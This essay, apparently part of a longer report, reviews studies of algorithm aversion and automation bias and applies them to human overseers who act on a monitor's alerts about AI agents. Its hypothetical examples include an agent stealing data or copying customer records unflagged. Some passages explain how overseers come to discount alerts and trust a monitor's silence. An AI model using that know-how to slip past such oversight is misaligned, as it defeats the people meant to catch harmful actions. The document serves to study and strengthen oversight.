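Researchers disagree about what counts as algorithm aversion, which makes their results hard to compare. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* finds that some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others use it for a general disapproval of algorithms that might be better. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, defines it more broadly still, as an unwillingness to accept advice or decisions from algorithms. Three things that a researcher might measure are:

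- **Choosing an inferior human:** a person relies on human judgment although the algorithm is more accurate.
- **Using the algorithm less after an error:** a person relies on it less than before, whether or not it is still the best option.
- **Rejecting correct advice:** a person turns down a recommendation that was in fact right.

These can differ when an error reveals a real fault. Suppose a monitor reports that an AI agent is stealing data. The overseer investigates and finds that the agent was making a routine backup, and that the monitor can't distinguish the company's own storage from anyone else's, so it will raise the same alarm at every backup. The overseer starts ignoring alerts about backups and continues to act on the rest. A less careful overseer finds the same fault and ignores the monitor altogether.

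| Measure | Ignores backup alerts only | Ignores every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an inferior human | No | Yes, if the other alerts are worth acting on |
| Using the algorithm less after an error | Yes | Yes |
| Rejecting correct advice | Yes, if a backup alert happens to be real | Yes, whenever any alert is real |

Only the measure of inferior choices distinguishes the careful overseer from the careless one. Measuring a fall in use would count both as averse. Counting rejected correct advice has the same problem, and it also judges decisions in hindsight. If one backup in ten thousand really is a theft, the careful overseer will eventually ignore a correct alert, but that may have been the right decision given what anybody could have known at the time.

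People can't always tell which option is more accurate, as when an overseer has a new monitor. The 2015 experiments largely avoid this problem because 82% of the people who saw both forecasters had watched the model do better. They saw only 10 or 15 rounds, but the results correctly indicated that the model was the better forecaster.

The second premise requires only that people use an algorithm less after it makes an error. The pessimistic conclusion also requires that they reduce their use too much, so a study can support the premise without supporting the conclusion. A study can also test neither. For example, Antoniou had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The evaluations showed no aversion, but they provide little evidence about how people react after seeing an algorithm fail.

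### The wish for a near-perfect answer

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, argue that people leave a forecaster that is better on average because they have diminishing sensitivity to error. People care most about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, and once a forecast is badly wrong, a little more error hardly matters to them.

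A person's dislike of a forecasting method can be written as an expected penalty:

expected penalty = sum over all possible errors of (probability of the error × penalty for the error)

Suppose an algorithm's temperature forecasts are always 4 degrees off. A human forecaster is exactly right half the time and 10 degrees off the other half, for an average error of 5 degrees. If the penalty equals the error, the algorithm has the lower average penalty. A penalty equal to the square root of the error represents diminishing sensitivity, because each extra degree of error adds less to it. The algorithm's penalty is then 2 and the human's averages about 1.6, so a person with these preferences picks the human despite the larger average error.

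If the weather becomes easier to predict and the algorithm is always 1 degree off, its penalty falls to 1 and the same person switches to it. Uncertainty matters in the theory because even the best possible algorithm will rarely be almost exactly right in an unpredictable field, and a more erratic human can seem more likely to be.

Nine studies with 4,820 participants fit this account. People were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. They chose between methods by how likely each seemed to give a near-perfect answer and, other things being equal, preferred the one whose performance varied more.

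*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) extends the idea in 16 further studies of single-number predictions. For example, suppose a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with 5 the most common. Predicting the average, 3.2, minimizes squared error, but predicting 5 gives the best chance of being exactly right. Participants tended to make the kind of prediction most likely to be exactly right. Their preferences about error also affected choices involving real money.

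The 2015 results fit this account poorly. In the larger airline experiment, the model gave perfect answers 12% of the time and people 4%, and participants in every group believed that the model was more likely to be perfect. Anyone who wanted the best chance of a perfect answer should have chosen the model. Even among participants who thought it more likely than themselves to be perfect, 63% bet on it without seeing its results and 55% did after seeing them.

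In the student task, one group could have chosen their own forecasts because they hoped for a near-perfect answer, which fits better. People who saw only the model's results thought it would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 28% of the time, and that they would do so 33% of the time. The control group's estimates were 47% for the model and 37% for themselves, so seeing the model's results reversed which forecaster people expected to be near-perfect more often. Both groups overestimated the odds, as the model came that close about 18% of the time and people about 14%.

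*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a representative survey about uses such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending, also provides contrary evidence from outside the laboratory. It found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in how many errors people would accept. Accepting an error rate in a survey is different from choosing a forecaster, so both findings may be correct. But the survey is a reason not to treat the wish for a near-perfect answer as a general law.

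If the wish does carry over to alerts, it could do harm. An overseer who assumes every run with an 8% risk is safe will be right 92% of the time, even when pausing them all would do less harm overall. Dietvorst suggests that people may remember past predictions in rough categories such as "right", "almost right" and "wrong". An overseer who remembers alerts this way would overlook how accurately the monitor had stated the risk. However, Dietvorst's studies concerned predictions such as a temperature, and nobody in them had to prevent a disaster.

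### Errors by a generative AI tool

The 2015 experiments used simple statistical models, and people might react differently to a modern AI tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 participants, all US adults, watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. A summary then reminded them of the error rate.

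Participants next bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who bid at least that much paid the random price rather than their bid, and wrote instructions for the tool. Under this procedure, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the opportunity seems to be worth.

More errors led to lower bids. If the tool's success rate in the demonstration also held for the new diagrams, the opportunity would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents.

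| Errors in ten | Value at the observed success rate | Average bid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | $0.18 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | $0.11 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | $0.04 |

The tool's value fell by 20 cents from the top row to the bottom, while the average bid fell by only 6 cents. People undervalued the tool at every error rate, but the gap between value and bid narrowed as errors increased. If visible errors made people lose too much trust, the gap should have widened.

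The comparison is rough. Participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool. Some may have bid low to avoid the effort or the risk of losing money, and the rules kept every bid below 50 cents. Ten examples are also limited evidence. A fall of 6 cents is about what Bayes' rule would produce in someone whose earlier impressions of AI carried the same weight as 23 more demonstrations.

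The experiment therefore shows that use fell after errors, but it gives no clear sign of aversion in the stricter sense. Participants could not hand the task to a less accurate human, and use fell less than the tool's record alone would justify. Every participant had also already seen at least one error, so the bids could not show whether the first visible error causes most of the fall in use.

Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. They expected errors on easy diagrams to be more harmful, since a person who can manage the hard ones would seldom fail at the easy ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones. In a follow-up analysis, people who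 rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less when all five errors were on easy diagrams, but this result was exploratory and came from a small part of the sample. On this evidence, an overseer would not lose much more trust in a monitor after a silly false alarm than after an understandable mistake.

### Advice that only seems wrong

Overseers sometimes dismiss an alert without learning whether it was right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens next. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way an AI system arrives at its advice.) In the study, 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then received advice from an AI assistant, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate.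 They received no feedback about the person's true age.

To find moments when the AI would have seemed obviously wrong, the researchers counted rounds in which a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant then moved their estimate by no more than 5 percentage points. They counted these rounds only if the participant had revised an estimate at least once before. There were 3,122 such cases, about 5% of all rounds. In the round after such a case, participants revised their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% after other rounds.

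People were half as willing to listen after one apparent mistake, but this may be because the definition of such a mistake selects people who seldom listen anyway. Suppose one participant revises after 5% of recommendations and another after 40%, and neither ever reacts to a mistake. The first participant will ignore more of the AI's disagreements and so produce more "obvious mistakes". The round after an apparent mistake will therefore usually belong to that participant, who probably won't revise then either. The average revision rate after an apparent mistake will be low although nobody's behaviour has changed.

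To address this, Kovach and colleagues compared each participant's responses with that person's usual behaviour, controlling for the round number, the AI's recommendation and the participant's initial confidence. The gap of 11.3 percentage points shrank to 0.7, which is small enough to be chance. People still moved slightly less towards the AI's recommendation, also by about 0.7 percentage points on average. They did not respond differently to the AI in the second half of the session, as they might have if apparent mistakes had gradually reduced their trust.

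A participant who was sure the AI was wrong may have been mistaken. The AI's recommendations were correct 76% of the time, while participants' first estimates fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time. An overseer who investigates an alert and finds nothing has much better evidence of an error than these participants had, and may react more strongly.

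## Whether machines lose more trust than people for the same error

The third premise is that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's. If they judge a person just as harshly for the same errors, having a colleague pass on the monitor's alerts would not help.

A fair test gives all participants the same advice with the same mistakes, but tells some that it comes from a machine and others that it comes from a person. That person should be someone other than the participant, since people have separate reasons for preferring their own judgment. Keeping the advice identical is difficult because real human advice tends to differ from an AI system's. Kovach and colleagues suggest either deceiving participants about the source or choosing human advisers whose recommendations match the AI's.

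The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues do not compare reactions to the same error, because the human forecaster was usually the participant and made larger errors than the model. A 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and others, which Kovach and colleagues discuss, did hold the advice fixed, and people moved towards it by similar amounts whether it was labelled "human" or "AI". That is evidence against a general dislike of machine advice, but it does not show whether machines lose more trust than people after a mistake.

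### Advice after one bad forecast

*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) came much closer to a fair test. Participants made 14 forecasts about running a hospital's operating rooms, such as the average length of an operation, and were paid more for accuracy. Each received advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth round, when everyone got a forecast that was far off. Participants had shown no general preference for the human adviser, but after the bad forecast, those advised by the computer reduced their use of the advice more than those advised by a person.

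Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, then studied what happens when one adviser replaces another. The analysis covered 308 online workers, who made ten forecasts with one adviser and ten more with a replacement. The adviser was either a program called OptiLytics or an experienced surgeon called Logan. If the replacement was of the same kind, a second program or person was used. Prahl's software set each piece of advice at a fixed percentage better or worse than the participant's own forecast, so the quality of the advice didn't depend on chance.

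The replacement gave good advice for five rounds and bad advice in the sixth. The table compares the weight people gave the advice in the seventh round with the average weight they gave it over the first six.

| New adviser | Adviser it replaced | Fall in weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 0.27 |
| Machine | Machine | 0.11 |
| Human | Human | 0.20 |
| Human | Machine | 0.08 |

A machine that had replaced a person lost over three times as much trust as a person who had replaced a machine. But when each replaced an adviser of its own kind, the machine lost less trust than the person, though that difference could be due to chance. The machine's greater loss of trust therefore seems to depend on the contrast with the adviser it replaced.

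Even that conclusion is shaky, because people had followed the machine more eagerly when it took over from a human, so their reliance on it had further to fall. Across the last four rounds combined, the two groups with machine advisers no longer clearly differed. In the next experiment, which used forecasts about business and humanitarian relief, Prahl found that replacing the adviser had no effect on how much people used the advice.

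Kim and Park (2024), in *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making*, found that people lost more trust in a human expert than in an AI after the same errors, the opposite of what algorithm aversion predicts. Their 157 participants forecast a share price in 30 rounds, revising each forecast after seeing advice from an "AI system" or a "human expert". The two advisers gave identical predictions. In the seventeenth round the price jumped. For some participants it stayed at the new level, and for others it soon returned to its old pattern. People trusted both advisers about equally at the start, and the lasting jump damaged trust more than the brief one did.

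This comparison is well matched but small, with about 40 people in each of four groups. Two thirds of the participants were men, and Kovach and colleagues found that men changed their minds more than women did when an AI system contradicted a view they held strongly. A more balanced sample might have produced results less favorable to the AI.

Some older work also suggests that machines do not lose more trust than people for the same error. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" than from a person, and kept this preference after seeing the system err.

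Other studies find a large loss of trust in machines after an error but don't test whether people would lose as much. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, found that a single error by an automated financial adviser accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust among 294 people. They conclude that trust in AI is unusually sensitive to error, but no human adviser made an error in their experiment. They compared human and automated advisers in a separate study of 189 people, who preferred the automated adviser before any error had occurred.

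### Blame and willingness to use the advice again

People's anger at an adviser doesn't always match their willingness to keep listening. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, measured both. Participants read a story in which John, who was short of money, was wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage. The story blamed the mistake entirely on either an algorithm or a human employee. The analysis covered 709 people, who answered on scales from 1 to 5.

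| Reaction | Algorithm erred | Human erred |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Accountability | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Improve the algorithm / train the person | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Stop using the algorithm / fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 |
| Keep using the company | 2.80 | 2.83 |

People blamed the algorithm less than the recruiter but were more in favor of getting rid of it. The gap on removal is the largest in the table, at nearly a full point, but it compares very different acts, because firing a recruiter takes away someone's living and switching off a program does no comparable harm. A fairer question would have been whether the recruiter should keep screening applicants.

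The gaps in acceptance and forgiveness are easier to interpret, and they are small. Whether an algorithm or a person made the error explained about 2% of the variation in each. Even the forgiveness score is ambiguous, since some people may find it as odd to forgive a program as to blame one. Blame also correlated only weakly (0.19) with wanting to drop the algorithm or fire the person.

This distinction helps explain the best-known contrary evidence, which comes from marketing. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. They attribute this to people seeing less of a mind in an algorithm and so holding it less responsible. Reactions were harsher if the algorithm could learn, or if the task was subjective or involved interacting with the customer.

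The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a summary of this research, advises companies not to publicise human supervision of an algorithm after such a crisis, even if the supervision works. Consumers reacted less harshly when they heard that the supervision was technological, perhaps because a human supervisor gives them somebody to blame.

None of this shows that people would keep using the algorithm. A customer may excuse a bank for a software error and still want a person to handle the next application. In the story about John, people were equally willing to keep using the company whether the algorithm or the employee had made the error, but they were much more willing to drop the algorithm than to fire the employee. Oversight depends on whether someone responds to the next alert, and a study of attitudes to a brand provides little evidence about that.

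People may also blame whoever uses the machine. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an AI assistant helped to catch and correct a human adviser's errors. People's trust fell mainly in the adviser, and the assistant got little or no credit. Because the human made the errors, the study doesn't test whether machines lose more trust for the same error, but it suggests that people direct their judgment at the human they are dealing with. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a related 2013 finding that people think less of professionals who seek advice from an algorithm than of those who ask another person. An overseer who expects criticism for pausing an agent because of a machine's alert might ignore the alert, even if they think the machine is no worse than a colleague.

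### Why people might judge a machine more harshly

The most popular explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Dzindolet and colleagues developed the idea in 2003, and Madhavan and Wiegmann set it out in 2007 as the "perfect automation schema", where a schema is a set of background assumptions. People assume that a person will be adaptable but fallible and that a machine will be consistent, so a machine's mistake surprises them more.

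If this is right, people should follow a machine more than a person at first, then cut back more sharply after it makes an error. They should also react less to a machine's error if an earlier machine has already failed. Prahl's replacement experiment fits both predictions. In the first three rounds after the change, people gave a weight of 0.54 to a machine that had replaced a human and 0.44 to a human who had replaced a machine. After a bad forecast, the machine that had replaced another machine lost less than half as much weight as the one that had replaced a human.

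One result from Renier and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this explanation. They told some participants that such algorithms make as many mistakes as human staff, and told others that they make fewer. The first message should have lowered expectations and softened the reaction, but both groups reacted alike. A single sentence in a story may not be enough to change what people expect of machines. Renier and colleagues suggest instead that people who see an algorithm err may decide it is "broken" and stop caring how it usually performs.

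Another explanation is that people think machines cannot learn from their mistakes. If so, they should react less harshly to a system that seems able to adapt. In *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, about 650 people rated their trust in a forecasting system after it made an error. The average rating was 67.1 when the system was called "AI" and 62.7 when it was called an "algorithm", and people saw the "algorithm" as more mechanical and repetitive. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the word "AI" may suggest many things besides learning.

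The marketing research seems to contradict this finding, since consumers judged an algorithm more harshly if it learns. Both findings can be right if an ability to learn makes a system seem more responsible for the harm and also more likely to do better next time. Kim and Park's result also fits, because people who expect an expert to adapt may be especially disappointed when the price has changed permanently and the expert keeps getting it wrong.

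People may also take a machine's error as a sign of a fault that will produce the same error again, while blaming a person's error on a bad day. If so, a repeated error should reduce trust in the machine much more than a one-off slip with an obvious outside cause. The greater loss of trust after a lasting price jump fits this account, but it applied to the human expert too. People should also lose trust mainly in similar cases. Prahl's experiment could not test this because the bad advice came in a set round regardless of what was being forecast, so participants had no type of case to avoid.

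### When a larger penalty is reasonable

It makes no sense to expect perfection from a monitor that reports a risk of 8%. Whether the belief that a machine cannot learn is true depends on how the company runs it. A monitor trained once and then left alone will treat tomorrow's backup exactly as it treated today's. If its developers retrain it on the results of the overseer's investigations, it may improve faster than a colleague would. For a fixed system, part of the extra loss of trust could therefore be sound reasoning, though Prahl and other researchers tend to treat it as a bias.

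Suppose the monitor and a human colleague each mistake a routine backup for theft. The overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it flag every backup, and a 10% chance that the colleague will go on making the same mistake. Without such a fault, either would wrongly flag one backup in a hundred. The chance of a false alarm at the next backup is then about 51% for the monitor and 11% for the colleague:

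- monitor: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505
- colleague: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The overseer is right to lose more trust in the monitor here, but only over backups.

### How large and how general the extra penalty is

In Prahl's four groups, averaged over both kinds of predecessor, weight of advice fell by 0.19 for machines and 0.14 for humans after the bad forecast. The difference of about 0.05 is a rough estimate and could easily be chance. If an overseer would have put the risk at 3% and then sees an alert at 8%, an extra fall of 0.05 lowers the final estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. The average fall across all four groups, 0.17, lowers it by about 0.8 points. The widest gap, between the machine that replaced a human and the human who replaced a machine, amounts to only one point.

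The extra penalty also does not appear everywhere. It showed up after a single bad hospital forecast and, more weakly, in people's reactions to the story about John, but it reversed for share prices. Companies that have just replaced human reviewers with a monitor have the most reason to expect it, although Prahl's later experiment makes even that uncertain. These experiments also used forecasts or finished decisions rather than alerts.

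The pessimistic argument doesn't require machines to lose more trust than people for the same error, because people penalise human advisers too. A human who replaced another human lost 0.20 after one bad forecast, more than a machine that replaced another machine did.

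## Algorithm appreciation and over-reliance on machines

The strongest objection to premises 2 and 3 is that people often trust machines too much. If so, the company should worry more about overseers who never question the monitor than about those who ignore it. Research on automation bias supports this view, as do experiments on algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm.

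### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues could truthfully attribute the same advice to people or to an algorithm, because it was an average of many people's estimates and averaging is a simple algorithm. The advice was also good; in the weight-guessing experiment, it was 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

Other participants forecast songs' ranks on the next Billboard Hot 100 or predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another. The table also includes two later experiments in which the human advice came from one person.

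| Task | Participants | Weight if from an algorithm | Weight if from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A stranger's weight, one human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A visual estimate, one human adviser | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than human advice every time, even when judging romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the attraction result. On average, the researchers expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 0.1 less.

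People can prefer a machine's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In the largest experiment, participants knew that the human advice was one random person's guess and that the algorithm drew on 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards the person's guess and all the way to the algorithm's. On a scale where 1 means fully adopting the advice, they fell short by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm, so they underused the algorithm's advice more, even though they followed it more closely than the person's.

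### Experts and people who compare advice with their own judgment

People prefer algorithms less strongly when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues repeated Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts from anyone. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% bet on the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people rated their own forecasts above another participant's.

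Expertise made a bigger difference to how much people relied on algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs. Both groups estimated a stranger's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the usual weight of about 0.30. After receiving the algorithm's advice, the online workers made more accurate forecasts than the professionals.

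Three forecasts is a small sample, and the advice on one of them was poor, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. But overseers have more in common with the professionals than with the online workers. If overseers discount advice from any source, they will also discount calibrated alerts, whether or not premises 2 and 3 are true.

### How appreciation and aversion can both be true

Logg and colleagues measured how people treat an algorithm before they know how well it performs, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured what changes once people have seen it err. The results are compatible, since people in Dietvorst's 2015 experiments who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were about evenly split.

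People might still give machine advice more weight than human advice after an error. Suppose they start with the weights in the first row of the table, 0.45 for an algorithm and 0.30 for a person. If one bad forecast then lowers these weights by the average amounts in Prahl's replacement experiment, 0.19 for machines and 0.14 for humans, the algorithm ends at 0.26 and the person at 0.16. This only illustrates that a machine can lose more trust than a person and still be trusted more, because the figures come from different tasks.

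The type of decision also matters. Most of Logg and colleagues' experiments let people blend the advice with their own estimate, while the 2015 experiments forced an all-or-nothing choice. An overseer does some of each, first estimating the risk and then either pausing the agent or letting it run. The overseer in the earlier example would put the risk at 3% without the 8% alert and should pause the agent above 5%. Giving the alert a weight of 0.45 raises the estimate to 5.25%, so the overseer pauses the agent, while a weight of 0.30 raises it to only 4.5% and the agent keeps running. A modest difference in weight can therefore change the decision, but only when the estimate is close to the threshold.

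People can also rely on the same machine too much in some cases and too little in others. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, cites work by Balakrishnan and others in which people combined their own judgment with an algorithm's. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own information was more valuable, and too little when that information was less valuable.

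An overseer who gives every alert the same weight would produce this pattern. Suppose they always move their own estimate 40% of the way towards the monitor's figure. That is too far if they know that the agent has no access to anything it could damage, and not far enough if they know nothing about the task. This overseer has no general bias for or against machines, and telling them to trust the monitor more would reduce their under-reliance in the second case but worsen their over-reliance in the first.

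### What the meta-analyses measure

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Three from 2025 compare how people respond to AI and to humans, using a measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation of the responses

A negative d means people responded less favourably to AI. If responses follow a bell curve, at a d of −0.21 a random person judging the AI would be more favourable than a random person judging the human about 44% of the time. With no difference, the figure would be 50%.

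Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, looked for conditions that separate aversion to AI from appreciation of it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, studied consumers' responses to AI, and Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, studied willingness to accept AI in place of a human.

| Meta-analysis | Effect sizes | Participants | Average d |
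|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 442 | 82,078 | 0.27 under favourable conditions, −0.50 otherwise |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |

People favour AI when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not require considering someone's personal circumstances. According to MIT Sloan, examples include predicting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting. Coders rated each task on both points, so the ratings may differ from what the participants believed.

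Reading thousands of lines of an agent's activity probably meets both conditions, so overseers would probably start out favourable to a monitor. After twenty false alarms, though, an overseer may no longer think the monitor is more capable than a person. Visible errors could turn appreciation into aversion in this way, but Qin and colleagues did not test whether they do.

The averages are small and negative, but the effect varies widely between studies. In Zehnle and colleagues' analysis files, the 95% prediction interval runs from −1.20 to 0.78, which means the true effect in a new study would probably fall within that range. The average was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not.

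This helps explain some older results that seem to contradict those of Logg and colleagues. Dietvorst and colleagues cite two studies, from 2006 and 2009, in which people gave human input more weight than an algorithm's. The human in the 2006 study was a doctor, whereas Logg and colleagues used the guesses of ordinary participants. An overseer might therefore give a monitor's alert more weight than an untrained colleague's hunch, but less than a security engineer's warning.

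People's acceptance of AI also depends on how much it does on its own. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, which could be chance, for AI with limited autonomy. Li and colleagues likewise found that acceptance was 0.34 lower for AI that carries out decisions than for AI that only advises, after adjusting for other differences between the studies. A monitor that sends alerts and leaves the decision to a person should therefore meet little initial resistance, though one that pauses agents by itself might meet more.

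Reluctance also seems to be shrinking. Li and colleagues estimate that d rises by 0.02 a year, which would close a gap of 0.15 in seven or eight years if it continued. Zehnle and colleagues found that the average moved from −0.42 in 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 from 2020 on. In the later period, people rated AI about as competent as humans (0.02), but their behavioural responses still favoured humans (−0.19). People may come to think well of AI some time before they act on its advice. The newest studies in that analysis date from 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who now work with AI agents every day.

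The three meta-analyses don't test premise 2, because none examined whether seeing an error changed people's responses. Of the 83 articles Qin and colleagues pooled, listed in their supplement, only four mention errors or repairing trust in their titles. A few others, including Prahl and Van Swol's, also showed participants bad advice, but most asked about topics such as job interviews, news stories and restaurant service.

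Li and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of seeing an AI fail. They coded whether each study presented the AI as reliable and found no clear effect, but reading that a system is reliable is very different from watching it fail. The research also rarely measures actual behaviour, which accounts for only 15% of the effects that Zehnle and colleagues pooled. The meta-analyses are therefore good evidence that people have no strong general dislike of AI advice, but they are poor evidence about how an overseer will respond to an alert after seeing the system fail.

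### The two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?*. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

An overseer makes an error of commission if they pause an agent because the monitor reports that it is stealing data, even though the log plainly shows a routine backup. It is an error of omission to notice an agent copying customer records to an unknown address but let it continue because the monitor has not flagged it.

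An operator who pauses an agent because of an alert shows automation bias if they ignore evidence that this particular alert is false. Pausing an agent that turns out to be harmless is not automation bias in itself, since an alert can be worth acting on even when it is probably false.

If a pause costs $1,000 and a dangerous run does $50,000 of damage, one error of omission costs as much as fifty errors of commission. The monitor's record also makes omission more tempting, because the monitor is right 99.99% of the time when it is silent but only 8.3% of the time when it raises an alert. An overseer could easily learn to ignore its alerts and to assume a run is safe when there are none.

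Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The same monitor's record can therefore lead to both over-reliance and discounting.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested errors of commission in 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or younger and had some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

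The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues call the middle row of results automation bias and the bottom row algorithm aversion. They conclude that people rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. This appears to be strong evidence against the view that over-reliance is the usual danger.

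However, the bottom row probably overstates aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals roughly match the number of all rounds with AI advice. The 702 members of the public each played five easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds had AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580 rounds. The reported total is 1,592, and the cadets' total matches in the same way. The count therefore seems to include people who kept their answer because the AI had agreed with it.

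The published percentages can be roughly corrected. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258. If cadets' first answers were right as often under time pressure as in the practice rounds, 77% of the time, they would already have agreed with the AI in about 200 of these. That would leave about 30 real rejections of correct advice, compared with 20 cases of following wrong advice. For the public, who were right 52% of the time in practice, the same assumption would leave about 300 real rejections, compared with 143 cases of following wrong advice. Rejection may still be the more common error, but by much less than the published percentages suggest.

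Even a corrected count would not show that people distrust machines. Someone who never changes their mind, whoever gives the advice, would reject all the correct advice and accept none of the wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Comparing the AI with the human analyst is a better test. People switched about as often for both, with the AI ahead by one percentage point among the public and by less than half a point among cadets.

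The evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Training may explain the difference, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

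The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to change their answer. It also cannot show how trust changes after a mistake, since Kahn and colleagues describe feedback only in the practice rounds.

### Language-model answers and alerts

Much of the current worry about over-reliance concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Li and colleagues found that people accept this kind of general-purpose AI more readily than specialised systems, by 0.28 after adjusting for other differences. But being willing to use a language model is different from relying on it too much. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid less for a generative AI tool than its record justified.

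Conversation may change how well people judge an adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that people rely more on a system when they have heard or seen that it is more accurate, but that experiments have usually limited the advice to a fixed format, such as a yes-or-no cue. An open conversation gives people more information about the adviser's competence, but also gives the adviser more ways to persuade them, such as emotional language and appeals to authority.

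Findings about how people respond to a language model's answers may not apply to alerts. Someone who asks a language model a question can save work by accepting the answer, but an overseer who accepts an alert has to pause an agent, investigate and perhaps explain the delay to the waiting team, so ignoring the alert is easier. If people rely too much on language models mainly to save effort, the same habit would lead them to trust a monitor's silence and dismiss its alerts.

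A monitor built on a language model can blur this difference by giving reasons for its output. If it reports that an agent sent customer records to an unfamiliar address, the overseer can check that claim more easily than a bare figure of 8%. But a fluent explanation can be wrong. In the company's case, believing a wrong explanation wastes $1,000 if it supports a false alarm and costs $50,000 if it presents a dangerous run as safe.

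## False alarms and the response to the next alarm

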